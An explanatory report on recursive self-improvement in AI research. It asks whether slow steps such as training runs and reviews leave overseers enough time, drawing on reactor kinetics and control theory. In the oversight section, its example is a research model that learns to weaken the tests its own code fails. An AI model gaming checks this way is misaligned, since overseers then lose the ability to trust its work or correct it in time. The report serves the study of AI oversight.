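# Slow steps in automated AI research and whether they leave time for human oversight

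## How the AI research loop works and what overseeing it involves

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and development. The companies that build the most capable models now give much of this work to their existing models. A better model does the work better, so the company can build the next one sooner. A loop in which AI improves AI and the improved AI does the next round of work is usually called recursive self-improvement, though authors differ on how much of the work must be automated. The *Technical primer* (November 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, uses the term only for full automation, with no human intervention. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also includes partial forms, such as AI systems that prepare better training data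 for their successors.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Companies now run an early, partial version of this loop. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates that progress at Anthropic is roughly twice as fast as it was before. According to IFP, a think tank in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI has said it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

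Whether people can keep control of such a loop depends partly on how fast it turns, and that depends on its slowest steps.

### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop begins with decisions about which weakness of the current model to work on, which idea to test and how much computing power to use. People still make most of these decisions. The AI Security Institute notes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

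Two experiments give a sense of how much AI research can be automated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents (AI systems that work through a task on their own) tackled an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much they could close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of that technique's gains, though this was an early test against a single technique, so the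 figure may not carry over to others. In both experiments, people had picked the problem before the agents started.

The next step is writing the code, where AI does the largest share of the work (more than 80% of what Anthropic adds to its codebase), though its performance is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model.

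Researchers then use the code in small experiments. They try an idea on a small model first because a large one costs far more. The computing power used for these tests is called experiment compute, which excludes the power used for final training runs or for serving users. AI systems are strong at this stage once someone has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The company warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it shouldn't be read as a 52-fold gain in real training. AI systems have a more modest record on messier work. Udinmwen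 reports that OpenAI's agents finish, without help, 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours.

One system already combines these early stages. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which produces the idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, drafts the paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, though the workshop accepts 70% of submissions.

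Laboratories then retest promising ideas at larger scale, because an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The 97% result that Anthropic's agents achieved, for example, did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Each trial on a larger model also ties up more chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the decisions to scale, pause and deploy among those that people still make.

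The surviving ideas go into a training run, the long computation that produces the new model. Much of the work is watching for faults and repairing them, which agents do well. According to Udinmwen, they handle 79% of the checks on training runs at OpenAI. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the company's model, Claude, traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken two or three days.

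Staff then evaluate the model by testing what it can do and how it behaves. AI systems do much of the grading, with one model judging another's output. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes this practice as routine and enormous in scale. People still decide what a result means for release.

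The loop closes when researchers use the new model in their research. Toner and colleagues found that this often happens before the public gets access. Anthropic's chart of code output has separate entries for internal access to its model Claude Mythos Preview and for the model's release. The research cycle time, *T*, is the time an improvement in AI takes to produce faster research by a successor system, and it does not include public release. A company could in principle complete several cycles while outsiders saw only the model that preceded them.

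Real research is messier than this sequence. Epoch AI, a research group, has listed more than sixty tasks in a leading AI company's workflow, grouped into six categories, each task with a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Many projects also run at once and at different stages. The order of the stages still matters because it determines which stages have to wait for others.

### Rate limits and delays

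A stage can be slow because of a rate limit or a delay. A rate limit occurs when a scarce input caps how much research a laboratory can do per month, and getting more of that input raises the cap. A delay is the calendar time a result takes to arrive, which neither more input nor more parallel work shortens.

Suppose a laboratory has a hundred unrelated experiments to run, each taking one day, and enough chips to run ten at a time. The work takes ten days. Ten times as many chips would cut that to one day, but adding more would save no further time. If each experiment instead depends on the result of the one before, the work takes a hundred days however many chips the laboratory has. Toner and colleagues call this kind of trial and error serial experimentation. They raise it mainly for fields outside AI, but the same arithmetic applies to AI research.

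In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) also treat the need for fast-growing computing power and the time it takes to train new systems as separate possible obstacles to rapid progress.

Adding resources can speed up most real steps only partly. Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue of results, but each reviewer still needs time to read a long one. Easing one shortage can also worsen another. A company that uses agents to make up for a shortage of programmers may become shorter of chips, because agents need chips to run. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for agents, according to Fortune.

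The distinction matters for oversight because a rate limit reduces how much research gets done but has less effect on how fast any one project can go. A laboratory short of chips can still test a favoured idea quickly by giving it most of the chips. A delay in a step that every improvement must go through sets a minimum for *T*, whatever the laboratory's priorities.

### Amdahl's law

If only some stages get faster, the stages that stay slow limit the overall speedup. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* is, the overall speedup cannot exceed 1 / (1 − *p*).

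Take a project of 100 days, with 60 days of coding, 30 of waiting for runs and 10 of review.

| | Coding | Waiting | Review | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days | 100 days | 1.0× |
| Coding 20 times faster | 3 days | 30 days | 10 days | 43 days | 2.3× |
| Coding free | 0 days | 30 days | 10 days | 40 days | 2.5× |
| Coding 20 times faster, waiting halved | 3 days | 15 days | 10 days | 28 days | 3.6× |

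A twentyfold gain in coding speed makes the project a little more than twice as fast. After that, speeding up coding further would save at most three days, while halving the wait would save fifteen. Counts of AI activity can therefore mislead. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, but OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of agent use and code output. Anthropic has also seen this effect in practice, as human review became a new bottleneck once AI had multiplied the volume of code.

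The law applies to a fixed set of steps, but a laboratory can change those steps. If coding takes almost no effort, it becomes worth writing code just to speed up experiments, which starts to shorten the 30 days of waiting. A researcher who no longer writes code can also run several projects at once. Each still takes 40 days, but more of them finish every month, until the laboratory runs out of chips or reviewers. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

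Experts disagree about how far to rely on the law. Toner and colleagues describe several views that participants brought to a workshop in July 2025. In one, faster progress soon automates the slow steps too, so each bottleneck is temporary. In another, some steps remain hard to automate and keep the whole loop at a manageable pace. In a third, research keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so progress is fast but people remain central to it. Data may not settle the disagreement in time, because a bottleneck that nobody has observed may not exist or may not have started to slow research yet. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions typically flatten runaway growth in finite systems into an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

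### The four acts of oversight

Overseeing the loop involves four steps: noticing a change in the AI systems, understanding it, deciding what to do, and making the decision take effect. Toner and colleagues write of the ability to "notice, understand, and intervene". Intervening covers the last two steps, which are worth separating because different people often do them and either can stall.

Suppose a new model that is already doing research has learned to weaken the tests that its own code fails. Someone has to notice, perhaps through an alert from an automated monitor. Engineers must then work out whether this is a bug or a general tendency, and which other systems the faulty code has reached. Someone with the authority must choose between a correction, a partial withdrawal and a halt. Finally, the running jobs must stop, or a repaired model must replace every copy of the faulty one. The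 oversight delay, *d*, is the time from the change in the model until the response takes effect.

Amdahl's law applies to overseers as well as researchers. If overseers take ten days to notice a problem, five to understand it, four to decide what to do and one to stop it, the total delay, *d*, is 20 days, and an instant off switch would reduce it only to 19.

Automation can lengthen the early acts even as it shortens *T*. Toner and colleagues expect a heavily automated research process to leave fewer outputs that people can read and less time to read them. The AI Security Institute warns that faster progress could leave too little time to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. The delay also depends on who is watching. A company's own engineers can see a model from its first day of internal use, while a government may learn of it months later or through the company's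 announcement. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that if dangerous capabilities improve quickly enough, governments may fail to recognise a threat and so intervene late.

### When a slow step helps

A slow step helps oversight only if it slows the AI research loop more than it slows the overseers, and only while there is no faster way around it. The combined length of the slow steps is therefore not a reliable measure of the time available for oversight.

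Suppose that *T* is 100 days and *d* is 50, so that a response takes effect halfway through the next turn of the loop. A chip shortage then doubles *T* to 200 days. If the people who test models must wait for the same chips, *d* may also double, to 100 days, and the response still takes effect halfway through the turn. If the testers have their own chips and *d* stays at 50, the response takes effect a quarter of the way through. The shortage helps overseers keep up with the loop only in the second case. Human review is harder to assess because it slows the research but is also part of how people come to understand it. A company that removes reviewers to gain speed shortens *T* and may well lengthen *d*.

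A long training run delays only the improvements that need a new model. Agents that make experiments run faster, as in Anthropic's speed test, can accelerate research with the model a laboratory already has. If enough of the gain can come this way, the months a training run takes are a poor guide to how long people have to respond.

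## How one slow step limits the speed of a self-reinforcing loop

How much the wait for a new model slows the whole loop depends on how strongly each improvement feeds into the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives the exact relation in a small mathematical model of the loop.

### The parts of the model

Burtsev measures capability by what it costs to complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The scale is logarithmic, so equal steps are equal percentage cuts in cost. The speed of progress at any moment is a product:

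speed of progress = baseline pace × ease of the remaining research × boost from the AI of one cycle ago

The baseline pace includes everything that drives research apart from the feedback, such as staff, money and chips. The remaining research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Burtsev calls this the hardening of the frontier and measures it with σ, the percentage by which research productivity falls when capability rises by 1%.

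The boost also depends on the recursive gain, *a*, and the share of it that survives the research pipeline, χ. The recursive gain is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in AI would raise research productivity if nothing were lost. Some of the gain is lost because AI-generated work may fail its tests or never make it into the next model. Keeping people in the loop doesn't necessarily lower χ, because efficient human review can let most of the good work through. A fully automated process can also waste most of its output. The surviving gain takes effect one research cycle time, *T*, later.

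The reproduction number compares the surviving gain with the hardening:

*R* = χ*a* / σ

Suppose a laboratory's AI turns out 1% better than expected. If *a* is 3 and half the gain survives, research becomes 1.5% more productive one cycle later. If σ is 1, the same improvement also uses up enough easy ideas to make research 1% less productive. *R* is then 1.5, so the laboratory's lead over the expected path grows and produces a bigger boost in the next cycle. If σ were 2, *R* would be 0.75 and the lead would shrink, because the extra help would not make up for the harder problems.

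*R* doesn't depend on the baseline pace of progress, because doubling the staff and chips doubles both the effect of the boost and the speed at which the easy ideas run out. A company can therefore progress very fast with *R* below 1, or slowly with *R* above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related threshold in economic terms.

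### Why the cycle time sets a ceiling

In Burtsev's model, a small lead over the expected path changes each day by

*h* × (*R* × the lead one cycle ago − the lead today)

where *h* is the speed of progress multiplied by the hardening, σ. More researchers, agents or chips raise *h*.

Suppose the lead grows at a steady rate *g*. One cycle ago it was smaller by a factor of e^(*gT*). The lead can only keep growing if the bracket is positive, which means that *R* times the old lead must exceed the lead today. That requires e^(*gT*) to be less than *R*, or, taking logarithms,

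*g* < ln *R* / *T*

The limit does not depend on the amount of research, *h*. However much work goes on in parallel, the lead cannot grow more than *R*-fold in one cycle, because the current push depends on the lead one cycle earlier. The doubling time is 0.693/*g*, so it must exceed *T* × 0.693 / ln *R*.

| *R* | Shortest doubling time of a lead, *T* = 120 days | Shortest doubling time of a lead, *T* = 60 days |
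|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 456 days | 228 days |
| 2 | 120 days | 60 days |
| 4 | 60 days | 30 days |

Halving the cycle time halves the shortest doubling time. For stronger feedback to have the same effect, *R* would have to rise from 2 to 4.

These figures are limits, and a real loop may run far below them. If *R* = 2, *T* = 120 days, and progress over one cycle makes research about 10% harder, Burtsev's equation gives a doubling time of about 990 days. Increasing the research pace tenfold reduces that to 222 days, and another tenfold increase reduces it to 132. Further increases bring it closer to 120 days. The cycle time is therefore the main constraint only for a laboratory that already does a great deal of research in each cycle. A laboratory that does less can still speed up the loop considerably by doing more research.

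### What the ceiling leaves open

The ceiling applies to a small lead over an expected path, not to capability itself, which can rise as fast as the baseline pace allows. For example, a laboratory that opens a large data centre may speed up at once, without waiting for feedback.

One of Burtsev's simulations uses a scale on which today's AI is at 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm is at 1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is competent across a broad range of tasks, is at 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs far better on the same tasks, is at 0.8. Without feedback, getting from AGI to ASI takes 72 years in the simulation. With the strongest feedback he tries, it takes 0.45 years, less than the simulation's half-year cycle, because the gains from earlier cycles have raised the pace so much. A long cycle therefore doesn't guarantee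 that little will happen before it ends.

Burtsev chose the positions of AGI and ASI in the simulation for illustration, picked half a year as a plausible cycle time, and had no direct measurements of the feedback or the hardening, so the simulation isn't a forecast. The formula for the ceiling also simplifies by treating capability as a single number, assuming the other quantities change only slowly, and giving every improvement the same delay.

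The last of these matters most for the speed limit. Epidemiologists use the same formula for the spread of disease, with *T* as the time between one infection and the next. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses, applies it and assumes that all these intervals are equal. *Temporal Course of 2014 Ebola Virus Disease (EVD) Outbreak in West Africa* explains that when the intervals vary, the formula gives only an upper bound on *R* for an observed growth rate. So for a given *R* and average delay, uneven delays allow faster growth. If *R* is 2 and every gain takes 120 days to return, a lead takes at least 120 days to double. If half the gain returns after 10 days and half after 230, the average delay is still 120 days, but the shortest doubling time falls to 68 days.

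*T* may also shrink as AI improves. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies this case, using "generation time" for the time a feedback loop takes to go round once. Ord recounts a thought experiment by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. A fixed generation time rules this out, however large each improvement is, because only finitely many cycles fit into any finite period.

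Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects each loop's generation time to reach some minimum, after which growth might settle into a fast but steady exponential and later level off. He does not find this reassuring, because if AI made research ten times faster, even with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

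### Crossing the threshold unnoticed

The effect is small at first when *R* passes 1. If *R* is 1.05 and *T* is 120 days, a lead grows by at most 5% per cycle and takes at least 4.7 years to double. At the slower research pace used above, where a cycle makes research about 10% harder, doubling would take about 50 years. A chart of model performance would show the same trend as before, perhaps slightly steeper, and people could easily attribute the difference to new chips or a good idea.

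A sharp speed-up would not show that *R* has reached 1 either, since a company can speed up by spending more while *R* is still below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, *R* never reaches 1, yet the feedback brings AGI forward by about 2.7 years and ASI by about 22. In another, *R* peaks at about 1.06 and drops below 1 again well before AGI, but AGI still arrives after 12.9 years instead of 24. Much of that gain comes from feedback both below and above the threshold. In this model, then, gains behave differently once *R* passes 1, but the larger effects build up gradually around that point.

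*R* falls back in these simulations because Burtsev assumes that research becomes ever harder as capability nears the limit of the current paradigm, until the added difficulty outweighs any fixed amount of feedback. A new architecture or training method could raise that limit and push *R* above 1 again, so a loop could go through several bursts with slower periods in between. A slowdown would then be poor evidence that the danger had passed.

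To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to check whether each improvement in AI was more effective than the last at producing another. Burtsev suggests measuring the gain, the share that survives, the hardening and the cycle time separately. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training, pretraining (which builds the base model) and the later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. He also warns that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth will eventually explode, because that depends on how the loop behaves far beyond the observed range.

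### Several laboratories together

A laboratory with *R* below 1 can still belong to a group whose combined loop amplifies itself. Laboratories learn from one another's papers, hire one another's staff, and use some of the same software and models. An improvement at one can therefore raise productivity at another, and part of that gain may return to the first.

Suppose two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 on their own, and each passes on 0.4 of its gains to the other. An improvement of size 1 at the first laboratory produces improvements of 0.7 there and 0.4 at the second, for a total of 1.1. Those improvements produce more in the same way, and the next round's total is 1.21. If the laboratories were cut off from each other, the original improvement would shrink to 0.7 and then 0.49.

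Burtsev puts these numbers in a reproduction matrix, a table with a row and a column for each laboratory. The matrix's spectral radius is the factor by which gains eventually multiply from round to round, which is 1.1 in the example. When it is above 1, the network amplifies improvements even if each laboratory's effect on itself, shown on the diagonal, is below 1. Burtsev proves this for a network without delays. Delays slow the growth but do not change the threshold, because every influence in the network is positive.

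He also compares a simulated group of closed laboratories with a group of open ones. The closed group has a shorter cycle time (0.3 years against 0.5) and higher research effort. Its leading laboratory starts exactly at the threshold, while all three open laboratories start below it. The open group still gets from AGI to ASI sooner, in 2.8 years against 6.1, because its laboratories share so much of what they find. The numbers are invented, but they show a weakness in any rule that relies on companies' assessments of themselves. Every company could correctly report that its own loop was damped even though the industry's was not. Measuring how much findings spread between companies would require data from several competitors.

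### Delayed neutrons

Nuclear reactors show how a slow component can set the pace of a whole loop even when it is very small. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. Engineers use *k* for the average number of new splits that each split causes, so *k* corresponds to *R*. The reactor's power is steady when *k* is exactly 1 and grows when *k* is above 1.

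More than 99% of the neutrons from uranium-235 are prompt, meaning that they emerge almost instantly. The other 0.65% or so are delayed and emerge seconds later, as fragments of the split nuclei decay. *Nuclear Reactor Theory IV*, a set of lecture notes from Brigham Young University, works through the case of *k* = 1.001. If all the neutrons were prompt, with a lifetime of 0.00021 seconds, the power would grow 117-fold every second, far too fast to control. The delayed neutrons take about 12.8 seconds on average. Although they make up only 0.64% of the total in this calculation, they lengthen the average generation from 0.0002 to about 0.08 seconds. The power then grows by about 1.2% per second, so it takes 83 seconds to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72), instead of a fraction of a second. With the same figures, the fuller equations in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Kinetics* give 69 seconds.

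The few delayed neutrons can have this effect because the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the reaction by themselves. With *k* at 1.001, each split causes only about 0.995 new splits through prompt neutrons, and sustaining the reaction takes at least one. The reaction therefore cannot grow until the delayed neutrons cause the remaining splits.

As *k* rises, the reaction depends less on delayed neutrons. The MIT equations give a growth time of 69 seconds at *k* = 1.001 and about 4 seconds at 1.005. At about 1.0064, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction, a condition engineers call prompt critical, and the growth time is about 0.7 seconds. At 1.008 it is about 0.13 seconds. The growth time falls smoothly through the threshold, but a rise in *k* of less than one percentage point is enough to leave a person no time to react. According to *Stable Period Equation*, a page from a reactor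 training manual, operators never let the excess over 1 get close to the delayed neutrons' share in normal operation.

The physicist Enrico Fermi relied on this margin when his team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942. The US Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* records that the team reached a *k* of 1.0006 and ran the reactor for 28 minutes before Fermi ordered a control rod back in. Radioactivity doubled about every two minutes, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That gave people time to read the instruments, talk and move a rod by hand.

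### Fast and slow routes in AI research

AI research also has fast and slow routes. Suppose that better code and tools take 5 days to speed up research, that improvements requiring a new model take 120, and that the two routes together have an *R* of 1.5. The table gives the shortest possible doubling time of a lead for different splits of *R* between them, first with these delays and then with the slow route lengthened to 240 days.

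| *R* of fast route | *R* of slow route | New model takes 120 days | New model takes 240 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 125 days | 245 days |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 60 days | 108 days |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | 29 days | 35 days |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 10 days | 10 days |

The slow route limits the loop's speed only when the fast route cannot sustain itself. For example, when the fast route contributes 0.5, the doubling time nearly doubles if new models take twice as long to make. When it contributes 1.4, the same change has no visible effect.

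The slow training step begins to limit the loop's speed less well before the fast route reaches 1. When the fast route is at 0.9, each gain from a new model leads to a series of smaller gains in code and tools (0.9, then 0.81, and so on). Together with the original gain, these add up to ten times its size. A lead can then double in 60 days, half the 120 days it takes to produce a new model. A regulator who relied on the training cycle to judge the available time would be wrong, even though the fast route was still below 1.

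The most realistic row depends on how far AI can improve research without a new model. Ord describes loops that take seconds, such as an agent redesigning its own scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), and loops that take decades, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if everything else stays the same, since each affects only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept rewriting its scaffold around an unchanged model would probably make some progress and then stall, which would keep the fast route below 1 most of the time. His expectation is reasonable, but he offers no measurement to support it. A route that eventually stalls may also run above 1 for a while first, and even a few weeks is enough for many cycles of a short loop.

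### Where the parallel fails

*Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026), an essay on governing self-improving AI, compares training runs, chip factories and human approvals to the delayed neutrons in a reactor. Radioactive decay fixes the delay in a reactor, but people can shorten the delays in AI research, and companies have reason to try. Pesce identifies this as the comparison's main weakness. He points to systems that keep learning after release, which would not have to wait for the next training run, and to competitors that gain time by dropping an approval step.

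Another difference is that reactor operators want steady power, while AI companies want faster progress. Operators hold *k* at 1 and use the small margin above it only to raise output. Anything that raises *R* helps AI companies make faster progress, and nobody is trying to hold *R* at a set value.

*R* also changes between adjustments. In a reactor, the number of neutrons can grow many thousandfold while *k* stays roughly where the control rods have set it, at least at low power. In AI research, capability is what grows, and it affects *R* directly. Burtsev assumes that better AI lets a larger share of the gains survive the pipeline. A loop could therefore cross the threshold, or shift from its slow route to its fast one, without anyone deciding to change anything.

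Reactors and AI research also differ in how well people understand them. Engineers know what share of neutrons is delayed for each nuclear fuel, and Fermi predicted which movement of the control rod would make the reaction sustain itself. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* credits this understanding for the lack of an accident, and argues that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. Burtsev's own account supports the narrower point that existing evidence doesn't identify the gain, the surviving share or the hardening separately. A company that wanted to stay below the equivalent of prompt critical would therefore not know where that threshold was.

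Some reactors can cross that line safely because their fuel damps the reaction as it heats up, without anyone having to act. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that operators of TRIGA research reactors, which use specially designed fuel, deliberately make them prompt critical for short pulses. The closest equivalent in AI research is the hardening of the frontier, which Burtsev expects to end each burst of amplification. But while reactor designers choose fuel that damps the reaction before the core is damaged, nobody has chosen the level of capability at which AI research becomes too hard to continue at speed. That level may be well beyond the point at which people needed to step in.

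## How much delay feedback control can tolerate

Overseers use feedback control when they slow a loop that is running ahead of plan and ease off when it falls behind. They measure the loop's progress, compare it with the plan and correct the difference. Engineers have long studied how late such corrections can arrive and still work. The limit depends on how much the controlled system grows during the delay, so we can use it to compare the oversight delay, *d*, with the speed of the AI research loop.

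### Balancing a stick

The more a stick balanced on someone's palm leans, the faster the lean grows. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) models the stick as an upside-down pendulum on a moving cart. In this model, the lean grows faster for shorter sticks, doubling in about 0.22 seconds for a stick 1.5 metres long and in half that time for one a quarter of the length.

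The person needs about 0.3 seconds to see the lean and move the hand. In that time the lean of the long stick can grow 2.6-fold and that of the short stick 6.7-fold. Leong and Doyle prove that, in the worst case, an error in what the person sees is multiplied by at least these factors in the stick's movement, however well the person controls the hand. If the delay rises to half a second, the factors become 4.9 and 24. A short stick and a long delay together soon make balancing impossible, which anyone can check with an extendable pointer.

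The weight of the stick hardly matters. A 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick, apart from the effort of holding it up. Where the person looks matters a great deal, and balancing a long stick while watching a low point on it is harder than balancing a shorter one while watching its tip. Most of the delay comes from seeing, not from moving. A hand shaken in front of your face blurs, but it stays fairly sharp if you hold it still and shake your head at the same speed. The same muscles move the eyes in both cases, but a much faster reflex guides them when the head moves. For overseers of AI, this suggests that a quick off switch won't make up for slow or badly chosen measurements.

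### The simplest equation

A stick has inertia, which complicates the mathematics. The simplest case is a quantity whose distance from its target grows at a rate *g* if nobody intervenes, and which overseers push back in proportion to what that distance was *d* days ago:

daily change = *g* × (distance today) − *k* × (distance *d* days ago)

Here *k* is the strength of the correction. Without a delay, any *k* greater than *g* brings the quantity back to its target. With a delay, Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*, show that a correction of strength *k* works only if *d* is shorter than

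arccos(*g*/*k*) / √(*k*² − *g*²)

This longest delay shrinks as *k* increases, and it stays below 1/*g* even when the correction is barely stronger than the growth. So if *g* × *d* is 1 or more (a delay of at least 1.44 doubling times), no value of *k* works.

A rough argument shows why. The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so *k* must exceed *g*. But when the distance is shrinking, a reading from *d* days ago is too high by about *d* times the daily fall, so the overseers push too hard by *k* × *d* times the daily fall. If *k* × *d* is 1 or more, the excess push is at least as large as the fall that caused it, and the fall keeps itself going. So *k* must also stay below roughly 1/*d*, and both conditions can hold only if *g* is less than 1/*d*. The exact upper limit on *k* is somewhat higher than 1/*d* when the delay is short, but no value of *k* works once *g* × *d* reaches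 1.

In *Controlling Smart Matter*, Hogg and Huberman find that delay similarly narrows the range of workable correction strengths for a physical chain of elements that buckles unless small sensors and motors hold it straight. In their example, the strength must be at least 0.679 to stop the buckling, but no more than about the chain's damping divided by the delay. The two limits meet at a delay of 0.147 in their units, and no correction is stable at longer delays.

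The table shows how the range narrows in the simple equation.

| *g* × *d* | Delay in doubling times | Corrections that work, as multiples of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | 0.225 | 1 to 9.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.36 | 1 to 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.30 | 1 to 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.44 | none |

### Why correcting harder makes things worse

Suppose an AI system's capability is 100 points above an agreed path. Without intervention, the gap grows by 1% a day, doubling about every 69 days. The overseers take 50 days to respond, so *g* × *d* = 0.5. Each day, they push the gap down by 4% of its size 50 days earlier.

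After 41 days capability is back on the path. But the overseers are still acting on readings from when the gap was large, so they keep pushing it down. By day 100 capability is 188 points below the path. A shortfall also grows by itself, because weaker AI gives less help than planned. When the delayed readings start to show the shortfall, the overseers ease off and then push capability up. By day 200 it is about 350 points above the path, and the next swing will be larger.

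If they had corrected by 2% a day instead, capability would have overshot the path, falling to about 57 points below it, and then settled in smaller and smaller swings. With corrections of less than 1% a day, they would never have caught up with the growth.

Adding delay to a well-designed controller can have the same effect. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a controller follows its target almost perfectly until they add a slow motor between the controller and the machine. With the controller's settings unchanged, the system becomes unstable, because each correction arrives late enough to reinforce the error it was meant to remove. An oversight procedure that worked when AI progress was slow could fail the same way if a reorganisation added a few weeks of delay, or if the growth rate rose and nothing else changed.

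### A limit that leaves room for error

A system that is only just stable is of little practical use, so a realistic limit has to allow for mistakes. At *g* × *d* = 0.9, overseers would have to know the growth rate and the strength of their own response to within a few per cent, and nobody knows either of these for AI research.

Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, worked out such a limit on delay for governments that adjust public health measures according to daily test reports. Some governments, including the UK's until mid-March 2020, were trying to let the virus spread at a controlled rate by steering the number of infections along a planned path that hospitals could cope with.

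Casella first built a simple model of the epidemic in which people pass from exposed to infectious to ill. Reports arrive late because most people get tested only when they have serious symptoms, and laboratories then need time to process the tests. Deciding on a measure and putting it into effect takes another two to four days. The next step was to look at small departures from the planned path, which grow exponentially whenever each case causes more than one other. Casella then required that feedback should never magnify an outside disturbance more than about twofold, a common engineering standard for a controller that can survive errors in its model. A rule from the control theorist Karl Åström turns this requirement into

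*g* × *d* < 0.156

In other words, the delay must be less than 0.225 of the doubling time.

The delay in responding to the epidemic far exceeded this limit. Before the lockdowns, but after people had begun to change their behaviour, cases in China, Italy, France and the UK were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days. Governments would have had to respond within about 1.0 to 1.3 days, but the actual delay was 9 to 12 days. Casella found that with delays that long, steering the epidemic was feasible only if each case caused fewer than 1.1 others. Halving the delay would have raised that threshold to only 1.2.

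The result depends on several assumptions, most of them generous to the overseers. Casella assumed that they know how the disease spreads, how long the delay is and exactly how much each measure reduces infections, and that these things change slowly. But estimates at the time of how much a lockdown reduces transmission ranged from 10% to 80%. Casella also assumed a linear controller, which doubles its correction when the deviation doubles. No theorem shows that every other policy must obey the same limit, so 0.156 is only a benchmark for careful steering. The assumptions about knowledge look even more generous for AI research, because doctors could at least count infections.

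### What prediction can add

The limit of *g* × *d* = 1 applies to overseers who respond to an old reading as though it were current. They could instead estimate where the system will be when their response takes effect, and respond to that estimate.

Kunisch and Rodrigues design a controller of this kind. It starts from the best estimate of the present state and uses a model to predict the state one delay ahead, including the effects of corrections that it has sent but that have not yet arrived. Counting those corrections would have helped the overseers in the example above, who kept pushing because they ignored them. In a simulation of a process resembling the spread of heat, ordinary feedback with a delay of 0.1 time units was unstable, and adding the prediction made it stable. The method works even for long delays if the model is right, the delay is known and the estimate of the present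 state becomes exact.

Otherwise an error remains, which Kunisch and Rodrigues show is proportional to the error in the estimate. The remaining error also grows with the delay. To forecast a quantity that doubles every 60 days, overseers have to multiply today's reading by 2 if the delay is 60 days and by 8 if it is 180 days. Any error in the reading is multiplied by the same factor, e^(*gd*). Leong and Doyle found this factor for the stick, and their proof covers all controllers in their model, so prediction cannot avoid it.

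| *g* × *d* | Delay in doubling times | Growth of an error in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | 0.225 | 1.2-fold |
| 1 | 1.44 | 2.7-fold |
| 2 | 2.9 | 7.4-fold |
| 3 | 4.3 | 20-fold |

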